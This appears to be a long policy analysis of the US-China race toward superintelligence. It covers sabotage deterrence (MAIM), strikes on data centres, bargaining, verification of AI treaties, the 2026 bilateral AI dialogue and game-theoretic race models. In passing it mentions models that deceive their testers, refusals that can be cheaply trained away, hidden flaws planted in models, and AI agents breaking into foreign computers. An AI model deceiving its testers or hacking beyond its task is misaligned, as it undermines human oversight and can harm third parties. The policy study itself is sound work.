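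Attacking the supply chain might be more practical for China. A blockade of Taiwan would stop most new advanced chips from reaching American developers. But it would risk a war with the United States, and the chips already in American data centres would keep running.

Hackers could also try to damage trust in a model rather than the model itself. Delaney suggests that China might insert a hidden flaw into an American system, or claim to have done so. A general told that the targeting model might contain Chinese code would hesitate to rely on it. A false claim would take China almost no effort, though it would become less believable each time engineers checked and found nothing.

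Weak and strong security both carry risks. A government that wanted MAIM to work would keep its data centres far from cities and leave them open enough for rivals to see and sabotage. Delaney lists both measures, along with not pursuing the highest level of cybersecurity, as policies for people who prefer MAIM to an American race. But weaker security would also help thieves and terrorists. If security were so tight that a rival could neither spy on the project nor steal from it, the rival might feel it had to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja think this could apply most to Russia, whose own AI programme is weak.

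Few governments would deliberately leave their most valuable technology exposed. Washington is more likely to secure its AI companies as well as it can and accept that this will make Beijing nervous.

### Whether threats of sabotage would deter anyone

A threat deters only if carrying it out would leave the other side worse off than giving in. Rehman and colleagues argue that MAIM may fail this test, because a state loses its project whether it halts the work itself or a rival destroys it. A threatened state may as well carry on and hope that the sabotage fails.

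Suppose a project costs $500 billion and has a 50 percent chance of surviving sabotage. Going ahead is worthwhile if success would be worth more than $1 trillion. A government that expected superintelligence to give it lasting dominance would value success at far more than that. The threat of sabotage would be more likely to deter a government that expected only modest benefits, but such a government would be less dangerous in the first place.

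Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even against a state that refused to stop. That state would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and it might choose slower, less threatening methods. If it ignored repeated warnings, other countries would also learn more about its intentions. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to slow a rival, but it is much weaker than the claim that states will not start such projects.

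They also reject the charge from Rehman and colleagues that threatening sabotage is coercive, arguing that the coercion begins with the state that seeks total dominance and that its rivals are defending themselves. That argument might be persuasive in theory, but a government whose data centre has just burned down will probably see an attack. Each side could sincerely describe its own project as defensive and the other's as a bid for dominance.

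In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller notes that a state can discourage attacks by protecting its facilities, threatening to retaliate, or offering the rival a better alternative. The threat of retaliation is least convincing against covert sabotage, because the victim may not know whom to punish. That uncertainty makes covert sabotage less likely to escalate but easier to attempt. The victim could also blame the wrong country or mistake an accidental fire for an attack.

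### How likely sabotage is

Delaney splits the prediction that MAIM will restrain the United States into three claims and estimates the probability of each. He puts the chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence at about 70 percent. If China does expect that, he sees a 60 percent chance that it will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack. If it does so, he sees a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about a 25 percent chance that the prediction is right.

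The result is sensitive to his guesses. Lowering each by 10 points gives 15 percent, and raising each by 10 points gives 39 percent. The first two guesses also imply a 42 percent chance of successful sabotage, whether or not Washington gives in.

Delaney's estimate for China's beliefs looks high for 2026, since Chinese policy still focuses on using AI throughout the economy rather than on superintelligence. He notes that more influential people in China than in the United States appear to doubt that today's methods will lead to superintelligence. But he expects China to pay much closer attention as AI improves, and China's leaders could change their minds quickly after a frightening demonstration.

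The estimated chance that the United States would back down also seems too high if the attack is open. Pearl Harbor and the attacks of September 11, 2001 both led Americans to support war. Washington could back down more easily after a covert attack, because the public might never hear of it and officials could say they were slowing AI development for safety reasons. Delaney expects China to be willing to limit its own AI in exchange, which would make backing down easier still.

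If the American lead grows, China seems likely to try to hack or corrupt an American frontier project, because much of this work resembles ordinary espionage. An attempt that delays the Americans by six months is much less likely, and a missile strike on American soil would be very unlikely unless a war had already begun. A war over Taiwan could change that, because a government already exchanging missiles with the United States would see less added risk in hitting a data centre.

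### Data centres as targets in 2026

In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, the attacks knocked some American military capabilities offline.

Iran showed that a state will treat commercial data centres as military targets. But it was already in a conflict, and it hit buildings in countries without nuclear weapons. There is no sign that it was trying to stop anyone from developing superintelligence. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* points out that most American and Chinese data centres will be inside their home countries, which protects them from all but the most aggressive attacks.

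A US-led project would give up some of that protection if it moved its work to the Gulf for cheap energy. China or Iran could strike a site there without hitting American soil, and Washington would have to decide whether to fight over it. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) argues that the useful question is which assets and tasks can safely go to which countries. The allies could, for example, answer customers' questions from a data centre in Abu Dhabi but keep their most advanced training at home. Losing the Abu Dhabi site would then reduce their capacity without ending the project.

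In August Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, suggested that Washington should prepare for China nearing AGI first. His CNAS report recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene. The options range from diplomacy and espionage to cyberattacks and military strikes on the data centres that train and run the Chinese system. Stokes thinks cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation, and he calls military strikes the most dangerous choice. He also wants the United States to be ready to copy or steal Chinese AGI, a much less violent response to losing the race.

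Stokes proposed planning for such strikes, which TechRadar presented as advice to bomb China. Proposing a plan is weaker than recommending an attack, but governments also react to each other's plans. William Hartung, an arms analyst in Washington, warned that attacking Chinese data centres could start a war between two nuclear powers. The Chinese state-owned newspaper Global Times said in *Military strikes on China's data centers* that talk of using force against civilian infrastructure was "indistinguishable from terrorism". It stressed that CNAS has long advised the American government and that its ideas might become policy.

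A newspaper editorial is weak evidence of what Chinese military planners think. Still, those planners would be careless to ignore a proposal from a former White House official. They could respond by spreading China's chips over more sites and keeping its most advanced work secret. American agencies would then find it harder to tell whether a Chinese project was close to AGI, and would be more likely to fear that it was.

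Stokes also wants American agencies to work out what intelligence they would need before such an attack could be justified. That part of the exercise would be worth doing even if Washington never intended to strike. Officials would have to estimate how often their warnings would be wrong, without a crisis forcing them to decide within days.

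## Threats, promises and deals between the two sides

A country with a lead in AI might benefit from it without attacking anyone, by demanding concessions or by offering to hold back in return for something. The record of nuclear threats suggests that demands would win less than the leading country hoped. The trailing country would also have good reason to doubt any promise of restraint.

### What a lead could win in a negotiation

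The bargaining model in the previous section gives a rough estimate of what a lead is worth. If the leader would win a war with probability p, and fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1, both would rather accept any deal that gives the leader a share between p − 0.1 and p + 0.1 than fight.

| Leader's chance of winning | Cost of war to each side | Leader's share if they make a deal | Does an even split hold? |
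|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.40 to 0.60 | Yes |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.50 to 0.70 | Just |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.65 to 0.85 | No |
| 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.35 to 1 | Yes |

A modest lead may not gain the leader any concessions. If the leader has a 0.6 chance of winning a war, it expects 0.5 from fighting after losses. An even split already gives it that much, so its threat to fight for more is not believable. If its chance of winning is 0.75, it expects 0.65, and the follower does better by conceding the extra 0.15 than by refusing.

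The last row is closer to the situation of two nuclear powers. War is so destructive that the leader would rather keep an even split than fight, even though it would probably win. But the follower would also rather concede everything than fight, if it believed the leader would really go to war. The outcome then depends on which side will accept a greater risk of war, as in Fearon's auction of risk.

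The follower also has to believe the lead is real, or it will refuse the leader's terms. Washington could show what its AI can do, but some capabilities stop working once the other side has seen them. If American hackers proved they could shut down a Chinese port, Chinese engineers would find the weakness and fix it. Brendan Green and Austin Long describe this trade-off for secret weapons and intelligence methods in *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020).

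### What the American nuclear monopoly won

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, a much clearer lead than anyone has in AI. Secretary of State James Byrnes went to a London conference in September 1945 hoping the bomb would make the Soviet Union more cooperative about Eastern Europe. Soviet foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov joked about whether Byrnes had an atomic bomb in his pocket, and the conference ended without agreement. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948. When Stalin blockaded West Berlin that June, the United States sent B-29s, the type of bomber that had bombed Hiroshima, to Britain. The blockade lasted another ten months and ended only after an airlift had shown that the city could hold out.

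The US atomic monopoly was weaker than it sounds. The United States had nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 in mid-1948. It had also sent most of its soldiers home, while the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe. The bomb may have deterred attacks that Stalin would otherwise have ordered, but nobody can count those.

In *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017), Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann argue that this experience was typical. They think nuclear weapons work well for deterrence but poorly for *compellence*, which means forcing another state to give something up or change what it is doing. Among about 200 such threats between 1918 and 2001, states with nuclear weapons got their way about 20 percent of the time, and states without them about 32 percent. A nuclear attack would ruin whatever territory the attacker wanted. It would also leave the attacker far worse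 off than losing most disputes would, so the target doubts the threat.

Matthew Kroenig found a more favourable result in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), a study of 20 crises between nuclear-armed states. The side with more warheads achieved its aims 54 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for the side with fewer. With so few crises, a handful of debatable cases could change the result. The 20 percent figure also has a weakness, because weaker states may often give way before anyone makes an open threat, which would leave mostly the stubborn ones in the data. For example, Soviet troops left northern Iran in 1946 under American diplomatic pressure. Truman later claimed to have sent Stalin an ultimatum, but historians have found no record of one.

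Even by Kroenig's figures, the stronger side failed nearly half the time. That record gives little reason to expect that a lead in AI would make China give way on Taiwan, which it cares about more than almost anything else.

The comparison with AI is imperfect. An atomic bomb can only destroy a city, but a state with much better AI could disrupt one bank for an afternoon and then offer to stop. Smaller threats are easier to believe, so Sechser and Fuhrmann's reasons why nuclear threats fail apply less well to AI. But China has hundreds of nuclear weapons, whereas the Soviet Union had none during the American monopoly. A state that led in AI could probably win concessions on matters China cares about less, such as the terms of a trade agreement, but it would risk a nuclear crisis if it demanded much more.

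### Why a promise of restraint is hard to believe

A leader that wants to avoid a preventive attack has to reassure its rivals. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince them that it would never use a decisive advantage to threaten their survival, which the paper calls "trampling". They find two obstacles.

The *power shift problem* is that a penalty large enough to restrain the United States today might not restrain it after it had gained overwhelming power. For example, Washington could agree to forfeit $500 billion if it broke its word. That is a large sum now, but it might be trivial if AI had made the US economy ten times larger.

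The *type shift problem* is that intentions change. A president who made a sincere promise in 2027 would leave office in January 2029, and the next one might feel free to ignore it. The president who made the promise could also become more aggressive as domination started to look achievable. China has never seen how American leaders behave when no other country can stop them, so it has little evidence for predicting what they would do.

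Talk alone therefore proves little. Patell and Guest examine four kinds of *costly signal*, actions that burden the sender enough to be informative or to change what it wants to do later.

| Signal | When the United States pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge that would damage its reputation if broken |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Paying for research on making AI systems obey limits |
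| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Continuing to pay for that research every year |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it can recover the money by keeping the promise | Valuable assets held by a third party |

Let V be what an aggressive government would gain from exploiting its advantage over its rival, and m the cost of the signal. If the government has tied its hands, it incurs m only if it exploits the advantage. Exploiting is then worth V − m and holding back is worth 0, so it holds back when m is at least V. If it has incurred a sunk cost, exploiting is still worth V − m, but holding back is worth −m, so exploiting is better by V however large m is. An aggressive government would therefore accept a sunk cost to avoid being attacked while it was still vulnerable, then exploit its advantage anyway. Spreading the sunk cost over instalments fails for the same reason.

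Tying hands, or arranging to be penalised for breaking a commitment, works only if the penalty is enormous, and damage to a country's reputation probably isn't a large enough penalty. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to Beijing, and other governments could do little to a country that had become much more powerful than they were.

Reducible costs look more promising because they don't depend on anyone's anger. Patell and Guest suggest placing a large number of AI chips in a country that the United States does not control. American companies could keep using the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked a rival. The United States might try to take them back by force, but it would then have to overpower the host and the rival at once, which is harder than attacking the rival alone. Nobody knows how many chips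 would be enough, or whether any American government would agree to the arrangement.

### Taking the option away

*Foreclosure guarantees* would go further and make trampling impossible. The United States could build only AI systems that can't design certain weapons, or that refuse to, whoever asks. If China could be certain of this, it would have no reason to fear the systems.

With present technology, China could not be certain that the allied project's models would refuse to build weapons. Developers can't make models refuse reliably, and anyone with a model's parameters can cheaply retrain it to drop its refusals. China would also need proof that the project had no secret model. Harmless-looking research could still produce a dangerous weapon, since a better battery, for example, also improves an attack drone. And a model that refused to build weapons might help to build a successor that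 didn't. Rules that every future model had to inherit might prevent this, but they would also lock in any mistake the developers had made.

Patell and Guest also consider limits on the weapons themselves. A missile could carry a device that disables it if it enters Chinese airspace. This is easier to build than a missile that fires only in self-defence, because the device depends only on the missile's location, while a self-defence missile would need a way to determine who started the war. They also consider a switch that cuts the power to military data centres if it detects an American first strike. China might then try to trigger the switch by faking evidence of a strike, so Washington would want to be very sure that nobody could do this.

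These devices are speculative, but milder measures are available now and might help in combination. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. Congress could require the president to consult it before using force and to disclose covert operations sooner, and it could demand fuller reports on secret weapons that AI helped to design. Even these measures could backfire, because a new law on secret AI weapons might convince Beijing that the United States was about to have some.

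### When restraint could be enough

Patell and Guest think complete reassurance would be very hard if a rival was sure that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage and wanted to use it. They are more hopeful about a rival that is unsure whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States will get it, or whether Washington would use it. If the rival expects to catch up, the reassurance needs to hold only until then.

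In their model, uncertainty can keep China from attacking. China attacks if the chance of being trampled, multiplied by the harm that would do, exceeds the harm from a war. Suppose a war would do China half as much harm as being trampled, so it attacks only if it puts the chance above 50 percent. If China is sure that the United States will gain the advantage and 80 percent sure that Washington would exploit it, it attacks. But if China sees a 50 percent chance that the advantage is possible, and a 50 percent chance that the United States would get it first if it is, the chance of being trampled falls to 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 20 percent, and China waits.

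Preventing sabotage is harder. If sabotage were certain to work and did China only a tenth as much harm as being trampled, a 20 percent chance of being trampled would be enough to justify it. American measures would have to lower China's estimate of the chance that Washington is hostile from 80 percent to below 40. Restraint therefore looks much more useful for avoiding war than for protecting data centres from hackers.

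This would also be a smaller concession for the United States than it seems. An American government that never intends to destroy China gives up little by making that harder, and it reduces the risk of a war that would badly hurt the United States even if it won.

### Preparing for a rival to get there first

Mueller's three ways to avert an attack (protection, the threat of retaliation, and reassurance) can conflict. If the United States moved its data centres underground, for example, China would find them harder to sabotage but also harder to inspect.

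In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes that the two countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while the United States gathers better intelligence and keeps investing so that it does not fall far behind. Most of the effort would go into resilience, meaning dispersed data centres, stronger cybersecurity, and power and water systems that keep working after an attack. Mazarr wants each country to be able to strike back after an attack on its AI, as the nuclear powers could in the Cold War, and he offers this as an alternative to mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM).

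Mazarr's case depends on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly, through many small advances over a fairly long time, so that neither side faces a moment when it must attack or lose everything. If AI research were suddenly automated, that moment might come before either country was resilient. Under his plan, the United States would also stay level with China, which does not fit well with a policy of widening its lead to a year or two. China would have trouble believing reassurances from a country that was trying to get as far ahead as possible.

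Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy starts from the idea in nuclear planning that a force able to ride out a first attack doesn't need to fire as soon as it detects one. A country following the strategy would prepare for a period in which only its rival had AGI. It would need protected networks and secure nuclear forces to survive that period, and enough chips and skilled people to catch up quickly. If both countries were confident they could survive coming second, neither would have to cut corners or attack the other to avoid it.

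This is probably the most practical of the proposals, because a country can do most of it alone, without trusting anyone. It is useful even if AGI never arrives. But it would fail if the first country to get AGI could stop others from following, which that country might be tempted to do.

### What a deal could contain

The two governments could also agree on specific rules. Each is worth only as much as the other side's ability to check it.

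| Item | What the other side needs to check | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about serious incidents | Whether reports are honest and prompt | Low if the incident crosses the border, high if it stays inside a laboratory |
| Safety tests before release | Whether the tested model is the one in use | High, because developers can retrain it afterwards |
| Human control of nuclear launches | What software the command system runs | Very high, because the software is among a state's best-kept secrets |
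| No attacks on AI projects | Who caused a failure | High, because sabotage can look like an accident |
| A limit on the largest training runs | Where the chips are and what they are computing | High today, perhaps lower with new equipment |
| Shared benefits | Whether the promised goods arrive | Low, but the leader may stop supplying them |

In November 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country can inspect the other's command system, but each has its own reasons to keep the promise.

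Sharing the benefits of AI could make the follower more willing to accept limits. The leader could cut off access to a model in an American data centre during a later dispute, but it couldn't take back instructions for making a drug. China should therefore value such instructions more than access to a model. American negotiators would probably prefer to offer access, since it gives China a continuing reason to keep its side of the deal.

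### Whether either side could check

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) why only some technologies suit arms control. Inspectors must see enough to catch cheating, but not so much that they learn the other country's secrets. This is easiest when they can tell military uses from civilian ones, and when the technology is not used throughout the economy and armed forces. Long-range missiles meet both conditions, because civilian businesses don't use them and satellites can count their silos.

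Military and civilian uses of AI are hard to tell apart, because the same model can plan deliveries for a supermarket or for an invasion. An inspector checking every use would need access to banks, hospitals and military headquarters, which would also provide a good opportunity to spy. By this reasoning, AI is poorly suited to the kind of agreement that limited missiles.

Researchers who work on verification reply that a deal could cover only the largest training runs, which need thousands of specialised chips that only a few companies can make. Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model it was training, and the developer would keep a record of the whole training run. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and check that the fingerprints matched training the developer had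 declared. The fingerprint does not reveal the model, so inspectors could detect cheating without learning how the model worked.

A fairly small sample could be enough. If a fraction f of a country's registered chips has taken part in a forbidden run, and inspectors examine n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

If a country had a million registered chips and used 10,000 of them to cheat, inspectors who examined 300 at random would have about a 95 percent chance of catching it. But they would catch nothing if the 10,000 chips were instead unregistered and in a hidden data centre. Someone would therefore also have to track chips from the factory and look for buildings that use a suspicious amount of power.

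*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, proposes six partly independent checks, so that a side would have to defeat all of them to cheat. They include security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and protection for whistleblowers. Much of the technology still needs development. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that one family of chip-based controls would take several years.

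Trust in the equipment is another obstacle. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in its H20 chips, which the company denied building. Beijing would be even more suspicious of a chip that Washington had openly designed to report on its user. Devices attached to the chips might be easier to accept if both countries had built and inspected them together.

A limit based on chips also weakens as methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds a year, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would need about 11,000 in two years and 3,700 in three. The limit would have to keep falling, and would apply to more and more ordinary businesses.

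Vaynman and Volpe are probably right about military uses, which nobody has found a good way to inspect. Their argument is weaker for the biggest training runs, at least while those still need huge data centres. A treaty on training runs could slow the arrival of more dangerous models, but it would do little to limit how armies used the models they already had.

### Bargaining from a large lead or near parity

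Suppose a race has a 10 percent chance of ending in a disaster that leaves both countries with nothing, and that otherwise the winner takes the whole prize. A country with an 80 percent chance of winning if there is no disaster expects 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of the prize from racing, so it will not sign a deal that gives it less.

| Leader's chance of winning the race | Least the leader accepts | Least the follower accepts |
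|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 60% | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| 80% | 0.72 | 0.18 |

A deal is possible in every row, because avoiding the disaster saves 0.1 that the two sides can share. But only equal rivals would both accept an even split. A leader with an 80 percent chance of winning would accept an even split only if it thought the chance of disaster was above 37.5 percent. The follower would accept much less than half, but it would have to trust a stronger country to keep delivering that share.

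Early nuclear arms control fits this pattern. In June 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous atomic work under an international authority. The Americans would give up their bombs only once inspections were in place. Moscow wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the talks failed. The two countries first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, after the Soviet Union had caught up.

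The side that is ahead may still sign an agreement to limit arms if it doubts that its lead is worth the money. After the First World War, the United States could have built more battleships than Britain or Japan, but Congress did not want to pay for them. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set equal limits on American and British battleship tonnage and limited Japan to three-fifths as much. Compliance was also easier to check because battleships were easy to count.

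A large lead makes cheating on an agreement less dangerous for the leader. A Chinese violation that gained two months would change little if the United States were 18 months ahead, but it would put China in front if the US lead were only one month. Near-equal rivals have more reason to sign an agreement, but they need better inspections to do so safely.

The current gap of six or seven months gives neither side a strong reason to accept limits on its AI development. Washington believes it is winning. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Both would gain more from agreements that don't restrict development, such as agreements to warn each other about accidents.

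### The dialogue agreed in September 2026

The two governments agreed to discuss roughly that. According to the Chinese Commerce Ministry's account in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, trade negotiators met in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead the trade talks, took charge of a new AI dialogue and held its first session.

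After Xi's state visit that week, both governments announced the result in nearly identical words, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They said they would exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House called the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and promised the next exchange "by November", while the Chinese version called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and said "in November".

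Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the term "super intelligence", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. China's Foreign Ministry said only that it respected the American wording, and Chinese officials have continued to say "AI".

The governments disagree more seriously about where the talks should lead. The Chinese Foreign Ministry wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In October, Foreign Minister Wang Yi called for the two countries to discuss global rules, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November that the United States opposed global regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China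 Safety Coordination* (2026).

Washington's aims are narrower. Bessent has mentioned AI agents that nobody can control, and terrorists or criminals getting help with cyber and biological weapons. In a November speech reported in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he said he also expected the two countries to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. This would be a modest step, but they would need common tests before they could agree on any limit based on what a model can do.

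The incident channel exists mainly on paper. The Greek technology site InfoCom noted that the September announcement gave no starting date and did not say which incidents would count or what information each side would share. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on when to warn each other, and probably assign technical staff to do it. He suggests a warning when an AI agent breaks into computers in the other country. Chan would concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital.

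A working channel between the two governments could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power company during a test, Beijing might assume that Washington had ordered it. A call within the hour could help, especially if engineers sent evidence that Chinese experts could check. But a government that had ordered a real attack could make the same call, so the channel would work best if both sides had already used it honestly for smaller incidents.

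Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should work together against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The American rule against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies took effect the same day. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that Trump told a press conference on 20 November that the two countries could develop safeguards together, but added, "Whoever wins SI wins". He also said he would keep the limits on chip exports, so Chinese officials had little evidence of American restraint that week.

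Neither the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting nor Trump's remarks mentioned a completed November round or a working incident channel, and in early December it was still unclear whether either existed. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Their trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Bessent and He run both the trade and AI talks, so a new trade war could easily stop the AI dialogue.

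## How a lead changes the safety of the race

A lead could make AI development safer by giving the leader time. A company with nobody close behind it can test a model for months and stop if the tests go badly. If a competitor is two weeks behind, the company may release the model despite the risk. But a lead helps only if the leader uses the time to be careful. AI companies paused in 2026 because their own systems had alarmed them, not because they felt safely ahead.

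### How much care a lead can buy

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of the trade-off between speed and safety when several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

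Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is *enmity*, or how much a team dislikes a rival winning. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can let it win, which is worth s(1 − e) to the follower. Or the follower can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below s − D, which is worth about s − D. The follower prefers to let the leader win as long as

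s(1 − e) ≥ s − D, or s ≤ D/e.

The leader can therefore set its safety no higher than D/e. If it took any more care, the follower would cut corners and win. With e = 0.5, a lead of 0.1 gives safety of only 0.2, so the race ends in disaster four times out of five. A lead of 0.4 gives safety of 0.8, but only 0.4 if e rises to 1.

D measures a lead by the precautions it allows, not in months. At D = 0.4, the leader could take 40 percent of all possible precautions and still be level with a follower that took none. If complete safety would delay an American developer by 18 months, a seven-month lead would give a D of about 0.39, and safety of 0.78 at e = 0.5. If the delay would be three years, the same lead would give safety of only 0.39. Nobody knows how long the delay would really be, so the model can't turn the present American lead into a probability of disaster.

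Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when each team's capability is random. The figures below come from their formulas, with capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability | Risk if everyone knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

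Extra teams make the race more dangerous, because the best two are then likely to be closer together. The danger also grows when teams know how close the race is. Without that knowledge, a team gains little on average by dropping a precaution, because doing so often wouldn't change whether it wins. It has a much better reason to drop one if it knows a competitor is just ahead.

The model leaves out several things that could change these results. Each team in the model can only make its own AI safer by going slower, but real companies can share safety research. If Anthropic publishes a better way to detect a model that deceives its testers, OpenAI and DeepSeek can use it without repeating the work. The leader in the model also takes as much care as it can without losing its lead, because it has no other use for the lead. A real company could use a lead to win customers, and a government could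 use it to develop weapons. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also assumes a disaster hurts every team equally. A government that expected an accident to stay inside its rival's borders would worry less about causing a race.

### A leader that can pause

The teams in that model choose their level of safety once, whereas the two companies in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) can speed up, slow down or stop at any time. Knowledge of how to keep AI safe improves at its own steady rate, more slowly than AI can improve at full speed. The danger depends on how far the best AI model is ahead of that knowledge.

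In one possible equilibrium, the follower races to catch up, while the leader goes some distance beyond what is safe and then pauses until either safety research or the follower catches up. The lead gives the leader time, but perhaps less safety than one might expect. If safety research moves half as fast as AI can, a seven-month pause lets it catch up with only three and a half months of full-speed AI progress.

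Whether companies pause depends mainly on how dangerous they think racing is. Suppose profits grow by 10 percent a year if both race and by 5 percent if both keep pace with safety research. Racing then leaves both worse off if it adds more than about five percentage points a year to the risk of disaster. They may still race, because each wants to get ahead of the other. Fudenberg and Koh find that companies always race when the danger is low and always keep pace with safety research when it is high. In between, either can happen, and each company does what it expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh write about companies but think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

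Hidden progress makes pacing harder, because a company can build a larger lead before its competitor notices. Knowledge made the race more dangerous in the earlier table, but that model concerns a different kind of knowledge. In Armstrong's model, teams learn how strong the others are and then make a single choice, so they mainly use the knowledge to judge when cutting corners will benefit them. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can see what the other is doing and respond, so a company that pauses can hope its competitor will pause too. Governments that watch each other for years are closer to the second case.

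### Two countries choosing how fast to go

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), applies the prisoner's dilemma to two countries. Each chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. The country that gets AGI first receives A, and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the extra danger. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the other comes first with probability x, which is less than a half.

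A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c to the danger. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, the gain is 2. The table shows one country's payoff when c is less than 2 and when it is more than 2.

| What the countries do | Payoff if c = 1 | Payoff if c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 6 | 6 |
| This country accelerates alone | 7 | 5 |
| The other country accelerates alone | 3 | 1 |
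| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |

With c = 1, the countries are in a *prisoner's dilemma*. Each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if they both kept to the baseline pace. With c = 3, they are in a *coordination game*, in which neither wants to accelerate unless the other does. Even then, a country would have to be more than two-thirds sure that the other would hold back before doing so itself.

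Even if the disaster would be worse, a country is still tempted to follow a rival that is already racing. In the last two rows, accelerating is better by 2 points for either size of disaster, because the country suffers the added danger anyway. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that when the winner of a race gains a large advantage, players deploy AI early as if there were no risk, however large the catastrophe.

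Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Restraint is easier if ordinary AI already brings large benefits at the baseline pace, and if each country can detect and punish the other's acceleration. It is harder if AGI is likely to arrive soon. With c = 1 and a 10 percent chance of AGI in each round, the baseline pace has to earn only about 0.11 points a round more than accelerating alone for restraint to hold. With a 50 percent chance, it has to earn a full point more. Restraint that looks stable while AGI is far away could therefore break down as AGI gets closer.

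The two countries in the report are identical, so it doesn't show what a lead would do. A lead would give them different incentives. Suppose the leader would come first 80 percent of the time if both moved at the same speed. Accelerating alone could raise that by at most 20 percentage points, which is worth no more than 1.6 to the leader. If accelerating alone raised the follower's chance from 20 to 45 percent, it would be worth 2 to the follower. With c at 1.8, the leader would hold back if the follower did, but the follower would accelerate. The leader would then do best to accelerate too.

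A lead can make the leader more patient without slowing the race. A lead improves safety more if the follower is too far behind to cause a disaster, because the risk then depends only on what the leader chooses.

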